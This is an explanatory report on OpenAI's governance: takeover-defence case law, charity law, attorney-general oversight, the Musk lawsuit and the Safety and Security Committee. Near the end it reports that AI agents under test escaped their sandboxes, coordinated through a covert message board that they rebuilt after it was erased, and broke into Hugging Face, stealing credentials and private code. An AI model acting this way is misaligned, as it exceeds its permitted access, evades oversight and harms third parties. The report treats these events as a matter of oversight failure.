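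*Coster v. UIP* (2023) extended the *Unocal* test to boards that interfere with stockholders' votes. Marion Coster and another stockholder each owned half of a property company and could not agree on directors, so she asked a court to appoint a custodian. The board then sold a one-third stake to a long-serving employee, which broke the deadlock and left her outvoted. The Delaware Supreme Court asked whether the board faced a real threat, had proper motives, and responded reasonably without shutting out or coercing voters. It upheld the sale because a custodian could have damaged the business and the board had long planned to give the employee a stake. *The New Unocal* (2023) explains that the ruling folded a separate, stricter test for interference with voting into *Unocal*.

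### The craigslist case

None of these boards was mainly defending a public mission. The closest precedent for such a defence is Chandler's ruling in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010). Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster controlled craigslist, the classified advertising site, and ran it largely as a community service, charging only for job advertisements in certain cities and flat listings in New York.

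In 2004 eBay paid $32 million for a 28.4% stake in craigslist. It could elect one of the three directors through cumulative voting and veto harmful charter amendments. Under its agreement with the other two shareholders, eBay could compete with craigslist but would lose the veto if it did. In June 2007 it launched a rival site, Kijiji, in the United States.

Newmark and Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its shares, and it refused. After six months of legal advice, they adopted three measures in January 2008:

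- They adopted a pill with a 15% threshold for outsiders. It would also take effect if eBay or either of the two men acquired another 0.01% of the company.
- They staggered the board. With only one seat up for election each year, cumulative voting no longer guaranteed eBay a director.
- They offered one new share for every five on which a stockholder gave craigslist the first right to buy. The two men accepted and eBay declined, so its stake fell to 24.9%, just below the 25% it would have needed to elect one of three directors.

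eBay sued. According to Voss (2010), in *The eBay Decision*, this was the first Delaware ruling on a private company's pill. Newmark and Buckmaster argued that eBay might buy shares from their heirs after they died and abandon the site's public-service culture.

Chandler cancelled the pill. His main legal objection was to its purpose. Directors of an ordinary for-profit company can serve other interests, but doing so must eventually create value for stockholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. The two men openly rejected that aim. He admired their wish to serve communities and noted that nobody could have objected if they had been the only stockholders, but they had accepted millions of dollars from eBay.

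Chandler also found that the two men had not shown that craigslist had a distinctive culture or that this culture made the company more valuable, and he called free listings a "sales tactic". He concluded that they had really adopted the pill to punish eBay for competing.

The pill was also poorly suited to its supposed aim of protecting the culture. The two men could do that without it as long as they held a majority. The pill stopped eBay from selling its whole stake to one buyer, but this did not affect when the culture might change.

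The share offer failed the stricter test of entire fairness because Newmark and Buckmaster had approved it as directors and benefited from it as stockholders. The court upheld the staggered board because it did not affect who controlled craigslist, and keeping a competitor out of confidential board meetings was a rational aim.

A month earlier, the same court had upheld a pill at the bookseller Barnes & Noble. Mondaq (2010) reported that the pill had a 20% threshold, although the company's founder already held more than 30%. The board was trying to stop an investor from gradually gaining control, which is a threat to the stockholders themselves.

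### Would public benefit status have changed the result?

Delaware did not yet have PBCs when craigslist adopted its pill. Since a PBC's directors have to consider more than profit, a court could hardly reject a PBC's pill just because of Chandler's main legal objection, that the pill protected something other than stockholder value.

His factual findings would still be a problem for a PBC's board, which would have to identify a real threat to the public benefit and show that the pill reduced it. A pill meant to punish a competitor would fail regardless of the charter. On the same evidence, Newmark and Buckmaster would probably have lost even if craigslist had been a PBC.

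Courts apply enhanced scrutiny because directors facing a takeover may not be disinterested. A PBC's board might argue that it should be exempt because PBC law already protects disinterested directors, but that argument is weak if the directors' own jobs or shares are at stake. It would be stronger for directors who had neither at stake.

OpenAI Group's directors would have a better case for a poison pill than most directors, because of the mission-only rule in the company's certificate. If a bidder planned to close the company's safety teams, the directors could say that the pill was a safety decision. A court would still have to accept that description, and a bidder probably wouldn't announce such a plan.

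### What a nonprofit with control stock still needs

A nonprofit that appoints the whole board has little use for most of these defences, and a staggered board could weaken its control. At OpenAI Group, staggered terms would mainly delay the Foundation if it wanted to replace directors who were neglecting safety. Anthropic's planned staggered board makes more sense because it takes effect only after the founders' special share has gone.

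Limits on calling meetings add little if a meeting cannot change who controls the board. Section 203 is largely redundant too, because a hostile buyer cannot merge with the company unless directors chosen by the nonprofit agree. Its 15% threshold is based on votes rather than shares, so reaching it can take a larger stake. At Anthropic, a buyer would need about 30% of the Class A shares to hold 15% of the general vote.

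A pill could still be useful against a buyer who wants leverage rather than control of the board, like the 60% holder who could probably block OpenAI Group's mergers. A 15% threshold would discourage anyone from building such a stake, though the pill would need an exception for Microsoft's existing shares. The board could have a pill drafted in advance and adopt it only if a threat appeared, since it would then be easier to defend in court than a pill adopted against a vague future danger.

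Supermajority vote requirements are most useful as a backup, for instance to protect the mission clause if the nonprofit lost its special stock. Transfer restrictions matter most for the control share. If the nonprofit could sell that share with its powers intact, a bidder would need only the consent of the nonprofit's board to take control of the company.

A company's directors can sometimes use a poison pill against its controller. Potter Anderson's *A Note of Caution* describes how Conrad Black, who controlled the newspaper publisher Hollinger International, tried to sell control to the Barclay brothers and changed the company's bylaws to stop its board from resisting. A Delaware judge struck down the changes because Black had made them in bad faith, and upheld the board's pill. Directors of an AI company could try using a pill if its nonprofit agreed to an improper sale, but they would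 have to act before the nonprofit replaced them.

### Why it helps to fix the rights early

Courts are likely to treat a control share more leniently if it existed before investors bought their stock. The *Unocal* test applies when a board responds to a threat, and a share created in advance is not a response to any particular bidder. Investors can also read the charter and pay less for their shares if they dislike its terms.

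The craigslist ruling supports this. eBay had agreed to lose its veto over charter amendments if it competed with craigslist, and Chandler refused to restore the veto. But eBay had never agreed to the pill or to the dilution of its stake, and he cancelled both. Section 202 follows the same principle by exempting existing shares from new transfer restrictions unless their owners consent.

Suppose instead that OpenAI Group had only one-vote shares, a bidder owned 40% of them, and the board then gave the Foundation a new share with the sole right to elect directors. The bidder would sue, and the board would have to pass the test in *Coster*. The board might prove that the bidder posed a real threat to the mission, but a court would very probably find the new share preclusive, because it would permanently deprive the other stockholders of any say in electing directors.

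Creating the rights early does not protect every later use of them. As Black's case shows, Delaware courts can undo a legally permitted step if someone takes it for an improper purpose. For example, if the Foundation's directors withheld approval for a merger in order to obtain a personal payment, they could not defend themselves by showing that investors had known about the approval right from the start.

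## Charity law and the attorneys general

Charity law limits what the OpenAI Foundation's directors can do with its Class N stock. It governs what they must try to achieve with the control the stock gives them, what they may accept in exchange for that control, and who can sue them.

### What the directors owe, and to whom

A charity's directors owe the same duties of care and loyalty as a company's directors, but to the charity and its purpose instead of to investors. The California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI names the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries" as the recipients of these duties. Everyone is a beneficiary, because the mission is to make AGI benefit all of humanity.

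The leading Delaware case is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over a family foundation. The Delaware Supreme Court held that people who control a charity with a specific purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. They have no power to do anything that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to either. Not for Private Gain relied on this rule in April 2025 to argue that OpenAI's nonprofit could not lawfully give up control of the business, even if directors with no personal interest approved.

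The rule also allows the directors to turn down the highest price. Suppose a bidder that plans to cut safety testing offers the Foundation $200 billion to give up its control stock. Unlike Revlon's directors, who had to get the best price, the Foundation's directors have to consider whether $200 billion in grants would do more for the mission than control of OpenAI. They can refuse if they reasonably think it wouldn't, and they must refuse if the sale would clearly endanger the mission.

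Not for Private Gain went further and argued that no amount of money would serve the mission better than control of a leading AI company. That is probably too strong, since control is worth little if the company falls far behind its competitors. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) defended its structural changes as a way to pursue the mission "in the face of intense competition" from companies focused on private gain. A future board could use the same argument to justify giving up control.

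Courts would largely defer to the directors on either decision. In *Oberly*, the justices also held that judges should not second-guess whether a valid decision by a charity's directors was wise. Charity law is therefore strongest against directors who have a conflict of interest, fail to inform themselves or openly abandon the charity's purpose.

OpenAI's nonprofit and company boards share directors, which makes conflicts of interest a concern. The California agreement requires these directors to take annual training on their duties to each organization. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers.

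### Whether control has a price

The directors also have a duty not to transfer charitable assets for less than they are worth. Without this duty, insiders could enrich themselves by selling a charity's property cheaply to a company they owned. When Blue Cross of California became a for-profit insurer in the 1990s, California regulators pressed it to compensate the public, and two new foundations received about $3 billion.

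The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked OpenAI for details of its restructuring plan and the value of its assets, and set a deadline of 8 January 2025, according to CalMatters (2025).

OpenAI's critics disagreed about the remedy. Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that the nonprofit had become a "rubber stamp" for the business and should dissolve, with the value of its assets put to charitable use. Not for Private Gain called for the nonprofit to keep control. Taking the money makes sense if the nonprofit's directors would approve anything the company wanted, but it is a poor substitute for control if they are willing to stop a dangerous product.

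Control usually has a market value, because buyers pay more for a company they can run. Suppose a buyer would pay 30% more for OpenAI Group with control than without it. At the company's October 2025 value of $500 billion, the buyer could pay the Foundation up to $150 billion to give up its control stock, which is more than the Foundation's ordinary shares were worth at the time. The 30% is only illustrative, but the example shows how much a charity could lose by giving up control for nothing. The other stockholders would benefit instead, because a bidder could then take over the company by buying their shares.

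The Foundation has to value any control it gives up, but it would be much harder to argue that it must value control it keeps. The 2025 restructuring involved both, because the Foundation kept its power over the board but gave up other rights. Bonta's agreement not to object was based on the whole exchange being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The agreement gives no separate figure for the control rights.

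EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California groups, wants Bonta to obtain an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI lists its shares. Teri Olle of Economic Security Project's California branch, a member of the coalition, said Bonta should "revisit his agreement with OpenAI". A listing would give the ordinary shares a daily price, but not the Class N stock, which would not trade. A valuer could still estimate what a buyer would pay for control. It would be far harder to estimate what the public would lose if the nonprofit gave up its power to stop a dangerous model, and the directors would have to weigh that loss as well as the price.

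### Who can go to court

A charity's beneficiaries normally cannot sue its directors, so a state official does so on their behalf. Delaware News describes Delaware's attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". The current attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review of OpenAI in October 2024. California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, wherever they are incorporated, and the two offices can act independently.

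Very few people other than the attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose. California's law for its own charities allows suits by the charity, its officers, directors and members, and people with a contractual or property interest in its assets. The attorney general can also authorise a private person, called a relator, to sue on the state's behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. Under its 2017 bylaws the directors are the only members, so a suit from inside the nonprofit would probably need a director willing to sue the others.

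Everyone else can only ask an attorney general to act. The *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, published by the San Francisco Foundation, asked California to move OpenAI's charitable assets to independent nonprofits. In May 2026, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to investigate holdings in Cerebras, a chip company that does business with OpenAI. According to ArcaMax, the coalition called the stakes held by Sam Altman, two other OpenAI leaders and a former leader "evidence of self-dealing".

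Elon Musk also asked for the state's help, but Bonta declined in April 2025 to join his lawsuit. Bonta's office wrote that Musk had not shown how the lawsuit would benefit the public, and that he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, according to The Star's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). Musk's bid for the nonprofit had evidently made it harder for him to present himself as its defender.

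### Musk v. Altman

Musk went to trial in federal court without the state. He had given OpenAI about $44 million between 2015 and 2017, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning the founding mission, and of unjustly enriching themselves. His lawyer told the jury that they "stole a charity". OpenAI's lawyer answered that Musk had sued only after starting a competitor.

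After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to reach a unanimous verdict on 18 May 2026. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, which was about timing, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk had three years to sue. He argued that the period should start when he discovered the alleged misconduct, but no juror agreed that this made his claims timely.

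The verdict was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the verdict and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, Michigan Public (2026) reported. She dismissed both claims as untimely, Fortune noted. The jury therefore never considered whether Altman and Brockman had breached a trust. It also did not reach the claim that Microsoft had helped them, or OpenAI's defence that Musk's own conduct should bar his suit, according to Law360.

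Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Musk wrote on X that he would do so and called the ruling a "calendar technicality", according to *Musk loses OpenAI court battle*. Even if he won an appeal on timing, a court would still have to hear the merits to decide whether anyone had breached a trust.

The ruling leaves the attorneys general free to bring similar claims, since neither was a party to the case. They may also have more time, because California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust. That could allow a suit over the October 2025 restructuring until 2035, although Bonta's promise not to object would be an obstacle unless OpenAI had given him false or incomplete information.

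### Twenty-one days' notice

The California agreement gives the attorney general an early warning about the Foundation's control rights. The Foundation must give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group;
- a change to the company's mission in its certificate of incorporation;
- an amendment that would end the Foundation's sole right to appoint the company's directors or materially weaken the Class N stock in some other way;
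- moving the headquarters of the Foundation or the company out of California.

The notice must include every material fact, and the 21 days do not start until it does. If the Foundation sends notice of a sale on 1 March but does not disclose a side agreement with the buyer until 15 March, the period ends on 5 April instead of 22 March.

The attorney general can hire experts to examine the deal, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs. A deal for control of OpenAI could be very difficult to value, and a public office would otherwise have to pay for the valuation.

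The agreement also requires members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee to be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company to be available every quarter, or more often if needed. San Francisco's Superior Court decides disputes under the agreement. The agreement has no end date, and neither side can cancel it alone.

The agreement gives the attorney general 21 days' notice but does not require the office's consent, so the Foundation can go ahead after that period unless a court has stopped it. The attorney general could still use the time to demand missing information, commission a separate valuation, and tell the directors what it would take to avoid a lawsuit. OpenAI has changed its plans after such talks before.

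If the directors refused to back down, the attorney general could ask a judge for an order freezing the deal. The judge would consider whether the state was likely to win and which side a delay would hurt more. The state would have a simple case for breach of the agreement if the Foundation had skipped the notice. Otherwise, the state would have to show a breach of charity law, which would be difficult if the directors were disinterested and had a careful valuation, but much easier if they stood to profit or had accepted a low price.

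Three weeks is a short time to prepare such a case. The attorney general might have longer in a merger, because large deals often take months to close after signing. But the Foundation could surrender its control stock in a day once the notice period had passed.

The notice right also covers only formal consent. The Foundation does not have to give anyone notice before it reappoints directors who neglect the mission, or before it sells its ordinary shares, unless the sale would change who controls the company. A separate clause requires advance notice of material changes to the authority of the Safety and Security Committee, but does not specify how many days.

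### The Hershey Trust

The closest precedent for an attorney general blocking a sale of control involves the Hershey chocolate company. Milton Hershey founded a school for orphans in Pennsylvania in 1909 and later gave its trust control of the company. In 2002 the trust owned a little under a third of the shares but held about 77% of the votes, because most of its shares carried ten votes each.

More than half of the trust's wealth was in that one company, so its trustees decided to reduce the risk by selling. When the plan became public in July 2002, residents and workers in the town of Hershey protested, fearing for the local factories. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, went to the county court that supervises charitable trusts. He argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of any charitable trust, so the court should consider harm to the town even though the trust existed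 to support a school.

On 4 September the judge temporarily barred the trust from completing a sale. Two weeks later the trustees voted 10 to 7 to reject an offer of about $12.5 billion from Wrigley, the chewing-gum maker, and ended the sale. The delay and public pressure were enough to stop it, so Fisher never had to prove his case at a full trial.

That autumn, Pennsylvania's legislature expanded the attorney general's powers with a law that requires trustees in this position to notify the attorney general before giving up control of such a company. The law also lets the attorney general make them justify the sale in court. California's agreement with OpenAI is weaker, because the state has to go to court and show why the deal should not proceed.

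Critics thought Fisher had acted for political reasons. He was running for governor, and his office had earlier encouraged the trust to diversify. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated from share price movements that abandoning the sale cost Hershey's stockholders about $2.7 billion. The trust, and so the school it was meant to support, lost about $850 million of that. The estimate reflects what investors expected in 2002 and doesn't include any benefit to the town from abandoning the sale.

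In 2016 the snack company Mondelez offered about $23 billion for Hershey. It reportedly promised to protect jobs, move its headquarters to Hershey, Pennsylvania, and take the Hershey name, which would have appealed to the state's politicians. Hershey's board unanimously refused, and Mondelez gave up that August. No attorney general had to go to court this time. The trust held about 80% of the votes, so nobody could buy the company without its agreement.

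The trust had governance problems in 2016. The attorney general's office had been investigating its trustees' pay and conduct, and several trustees agreed to leave under a settlement that July. The voting rights protected the company's independence regardless of how well the trustees did their job.

The Hershey case suggests that a charity's control can last a very long time when a state official is willing to defend it. A bidder may have to win over both the trustees and the state, and the state may care about something other than the charity's purpose. California's agreement with OpenAI leaves room for the same problem, since it treats moving the headquarters like a change of control. The California Attorney General's announcement of the deal listed OpenAI's promise to stay in the state alongside its commitments on safety. A future attorney general who wanted to keep jobs in California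 could oppose a sale that was good for safety or accept one that was bad for it.

### California's lawsuit of November 2026

On 16 November, Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco's Superior Court, though not over OpenAI's control stock. His office had been investigating the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face and had subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

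In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. He says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses it of obstructing his investigation and alleges that it answered his subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Johnson (2026) also reports this response to the subpoenas in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

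An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had cooperated with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He did not sue for breach of charitable trust or of the 2025 agreement, and the complaint's introduction does not mention the agreement. Yet he blames the attack on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which the mission-only rule recorded in the agreement is supposed to prevent.

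The laws the attorney general chose apply to any business, so he does not have to prove what OpenAI's directors were thinking when they made safety decisions. These laws also let him seek civil penalties, whereas the agreement sets no penalty for breaking it. To enforce the mission-only rule, he would need evidence that directors had considered profit, which is most likely to be in OpenAI's internal records. If the lawsuit forces OpenAI to hand over those records, they could support a later claim under charity law, because the agreement reserves all of his rights.

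Suing the Foundation puts Bonta in an awkward position. He is responsible for protecting its charitable assets, and any penalty the Foundation had to pay would come out of them.

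## Pressures that voting rights do not stop

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its legal right to dismiss the company's chief executive, then agreed within five days to take him back. The directors gave way because other people could withhold things that OpenAI needed, not because anyone had bought shares or won an election.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November, four of the nonprofit's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he left the company the same day. In a public statement, the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications", but it gave no examples.

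Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. California law generally stops employers from enforcing a promise not to join a competitor, so the staff could easily have carried out their threat.

Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion and supplied its computing power, but it had no seat on the board and heard about the dismissal only shortly before the public did. On 20 November its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. Microsoft was ready to hire anyone who followed them, and it already had a licence to OpenAI's technology.

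Many employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. Few investors would pay that price for a company that had lost its chief executive and most of its staff. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

On the night of 21 November the directors agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined. Altman got his board seat back the following March.

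No voting right would have changed the outcome, because the directors already had every vote that mattered. If the nonprofit had held OpenAI's Class N stock in 2023, it could have appointed the company's directors, and they could have dismissed Altman. But the staff could still have left, Microsoft could have hired them, and Thrive could have withheld its money. Refusing to reinstate Altman might even have defeated the nonprofit's purpose, because the staff would have carried on much the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could have stopped them.

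Better preparation might have helped. The directors went through two interim chief executives in three days and told employees almost nothing about why they had dismissed Altman. According to OpenAI's summary of a later investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, the directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company, and they had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about what would happen if a board stopped a dangerous model. Employees might support a board that could show them a specific danger.

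Toner's complaint was largely that the board lacked information. She said on the *TED AI Show* in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Directors who learn of a product only after its launch cannot use their votes to prevent that launch.

### Directors on both boards

Most of the nonprofit's directors changed in the 2023 crisis, but the board kept its legal powers. Capture from inside can have a similar effect more slowly.

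Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. If the other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, wanted to replace the company's directors for neglecting safety, at least four of the nine would have to vote with them and so find fault with their own board.

Directors can be captured without anyone being dishonest. At OpenAI Group's board meetings, the nine directors hear the managers' forecasts and approve their plans. When they meet as the Foundation's board, they review decisions they have already made. Not For Private Gain warned in November 2025 that if directors on both boards were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove them would be "effectively meaningless".

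Shared directors have a practical advantage because they know far more about the company than outsiders would. A completely separate board might have to rely on whatever the managers chose to tell it, as Toner says hers did.

Some of the nine also have business interests connected with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six in September 2026. The table adds one holding, in Cerebras, from OpenAI Report Card to Not For Private Gain's list.

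| Director | Outside interest | Connection with OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments including Helion Energy, Retro Biosciences and Cerebras | Partners or suppliers |
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra | Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora; shares in Cerebras | Quora's Poe service is a large customer; Cerebras is a supplier |
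| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Global Infrastructure Partners | Partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Head of Nubank | Customer |
| Robin Vince | Head of BNY | Customer |

The most serious allegations concern OpenAI's purchases from companies in which its leaders own shares. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after its agreement with California, when Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned Cerebras shares. OpenAI has also been negotiating to buy electricity from Helion, in which Altman holds a stake of about $1.7 billion. According to OpenAI Report Card, a committee of the House of Representatives is investigating, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

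None of this proves that a director put a private interest first. Cerebras may have offered good chips at a good price. The effect on safety decisions is also hard to predict, since a bank that uses OpenAI's models has reasons to want them both soon and reliable. But a supplier's shareholders gain when OpenAI buys more computing power, and a pause in development would probably reduce those purchases.

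The California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who qualifies. Not For Private Gain accepts that the board meets a narrow definition of independence, because Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI. At the time of the restructuring, OpenAI did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence, according to LAist. When he announced the new structure, Taylor had presented the Foundation's control as what keeps the mission at the centre of the business.

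### The second Foundation-only director

OpenAI promised both attorneys general that a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring, which meant by late October 2026. In July it appointed Vélez and Vince to both boards, so neither appointment counted towards the promise. It appointed Christiano on 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline.

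Christiano meets the Delaware version of the promise, which requires at least two directors who do not serve on the company's board, according to Delaware News. California's version calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter, which could mean someone who was already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025, and Christiano was not. However, even OpenAI's critics treat the condition as met, and a newcomer from outside is probably more independent than an existing director who gave up one of two board seats.

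Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and has advised the US government on AI testing. He attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as an observer without a vote. The OpenAI Foundation said in its announcement that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". OpenAI Report Card suggests that bringing him in may have been a public-relations move during an uproar over safety.

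In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and that he was not endorsing OpenAI's practices by joining. He was encouraged that the other directors took the issue seriously, but he asked the public to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders could verify.

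### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

Christiano also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs. The Foundation's other powers mostly concern who sits on the company's board, but this committee can intervene in individual decisions.

OpenAI normally decides whether a model is safe to release under its Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. An internal staff group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the committee can demand further measures or stop the release, even if the model has passed every test in the framework. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the same information as its directors.

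The limits of these powers are unclear. The agreement refers to a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024, and to the contract that gives the committee its right to approve safety decisions, but OpenAI has published neither. Any member other than Kolter and Christiano also serves on the board whose decisions the committee reviews.

Kolter's testimony at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 is the best evidence that the committee uses its powers. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying, "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He added that many other releases were held up because the committee wanted more information before its final review. He reported no resistance from the company.

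Two formal requests and a number of informal delays suggest that the committee does more than sign papers. But Kolter did not say which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. He also spoke of requests, and a request the company accepts without argument does not show what would happen if the committee ordered a long, expensive delay that managers opposed.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. With suitable tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training and testing in August until it could move the work to more secure systems. Not For Private Gain credits the company for slowing down, but points out that the framework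 contained no safeguards for models at this level, so OpenAI had to improvise them.

OpenAI released Astra within days of the September announcement. The committee had the final say, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI has not explained what, if anything, the committee asked for before the release. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused the company of failing to publish promised risk assessments for Astra, including one on loss of control.

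### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested the committee's oversight of models that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI was training and testing the models in sandboxes, sealed environments meant to keep AI agents off the internet, but the agents got out. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code.

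OpenAI had several chances to prevent it:

- On 12 May, agents began using an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI noticed agents from separate sandboxes communicating that month but did not grasp what it meant.
- On 27 June, staff let a test continue despite suspicious activity.
- On 4 July, the agents crashed a server. OpenAI's repairs also erased the message board, but the agents found another way to communicate three days later.
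- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. The agents soon attacked Hugging Face, taking more than 17,000 separate actions over a weekend.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI had not realised for about a week that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI normally uses automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it has acknowledged that it did not run them on these tests.

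The committee's powers cover both the development and release of models. It has an obvious opportunity to act before a release, when the company has a finished model and wants permission to launch it, but may have no such opportunity during an internal test. The employees who let the tests continue on 27 June made a routine operational decision, and the public agreement does not require staff to tell the committee when a test goes wrong. Kolter's right to information would not have helped if staff had not told the company's board either.

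OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes. If it knew and let the tests continue, its judgement failed. If nobody told it, the Foundation had the authority to prevent the attack but lacked the information to use it. More votes would not have fixed either problem.

The California Department of Justice calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in its lawsuit, while OpenAI has described it as a "warning shot" and assigned the committee to oversee its investigation. In August OpenAI promised stricter safeguards and a revised Preparedness Framework. In November it announced four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They can publish their findings, but OpenAI may redact confidential details and ask for delays.

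The Foundation's special powers did not prevent the attack. But the attack is not good evidence that nonprofit control makes a company less safe, because models from Anthropic and Meta, which have very different owners, also broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the worst of the three, partly because so many agents coordinated with one another.

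### Who works for the committee

The committee consists of part-time directors. To check the company's claims about a model, they would need people who can examine test results, question engineers and notice what a report leaves out. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time for the Foundation on overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and in September it still had no chief executive.

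The committee may have staff despite the lack of evidence. OpenAI Group must lend the Foundation people and resources free of charge, under an agreement that neither has published. Some of those people may help the committee, but they would remain employees of the company they were checking.

Taylor's testimony at the trial gave the critics more reason to worry. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he answered that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was right that the nonprofit does not run a research lab, but when the Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it said the committee governs safety across all of OpenAI, which is much more than making grants.

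The Foundation can afford to hire specialists for the committee. Twenty specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $20 million, or 2% of the $1 billion that the Foundation planned to spend in its first year of large-scale giving. Under the California agreement, the Foundation's board also makes the final decision if it disagrees with the company about what support it needs. But nine of its directors serve on both boards, so mostly the same people would be on both sides of the dispute.

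Without its own staff, the committee depends on the company's safety teams, which have been unstable. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that OpenAI dissolved four of them in roughly two years, including the Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack. In early July, a senior safety and policy executive announced plans to leave on July 24, according to *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026).

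The company could settle some of these questions in its annual report. The California agreement requires OpenAI Group to publish a report at least once a year showing its progress towards the mission. The first anniversary passed on 28 October 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. The agreement sets no exact date, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the year.

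Not For Private Gain wants the report to say when the committee has used its powers, how many people support it and what anyone told it before the Hugging Face attack. Until OpenAI discloses more, the main public record of the committee's work is its chair's sworn testimony in a lawsuit brought by a competitor.

### Money and computing power

Funders and suppliers can influence a developer even if they have no votes, because it constantly needs money and computing power. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 alone, at a valuation of $852 billion.

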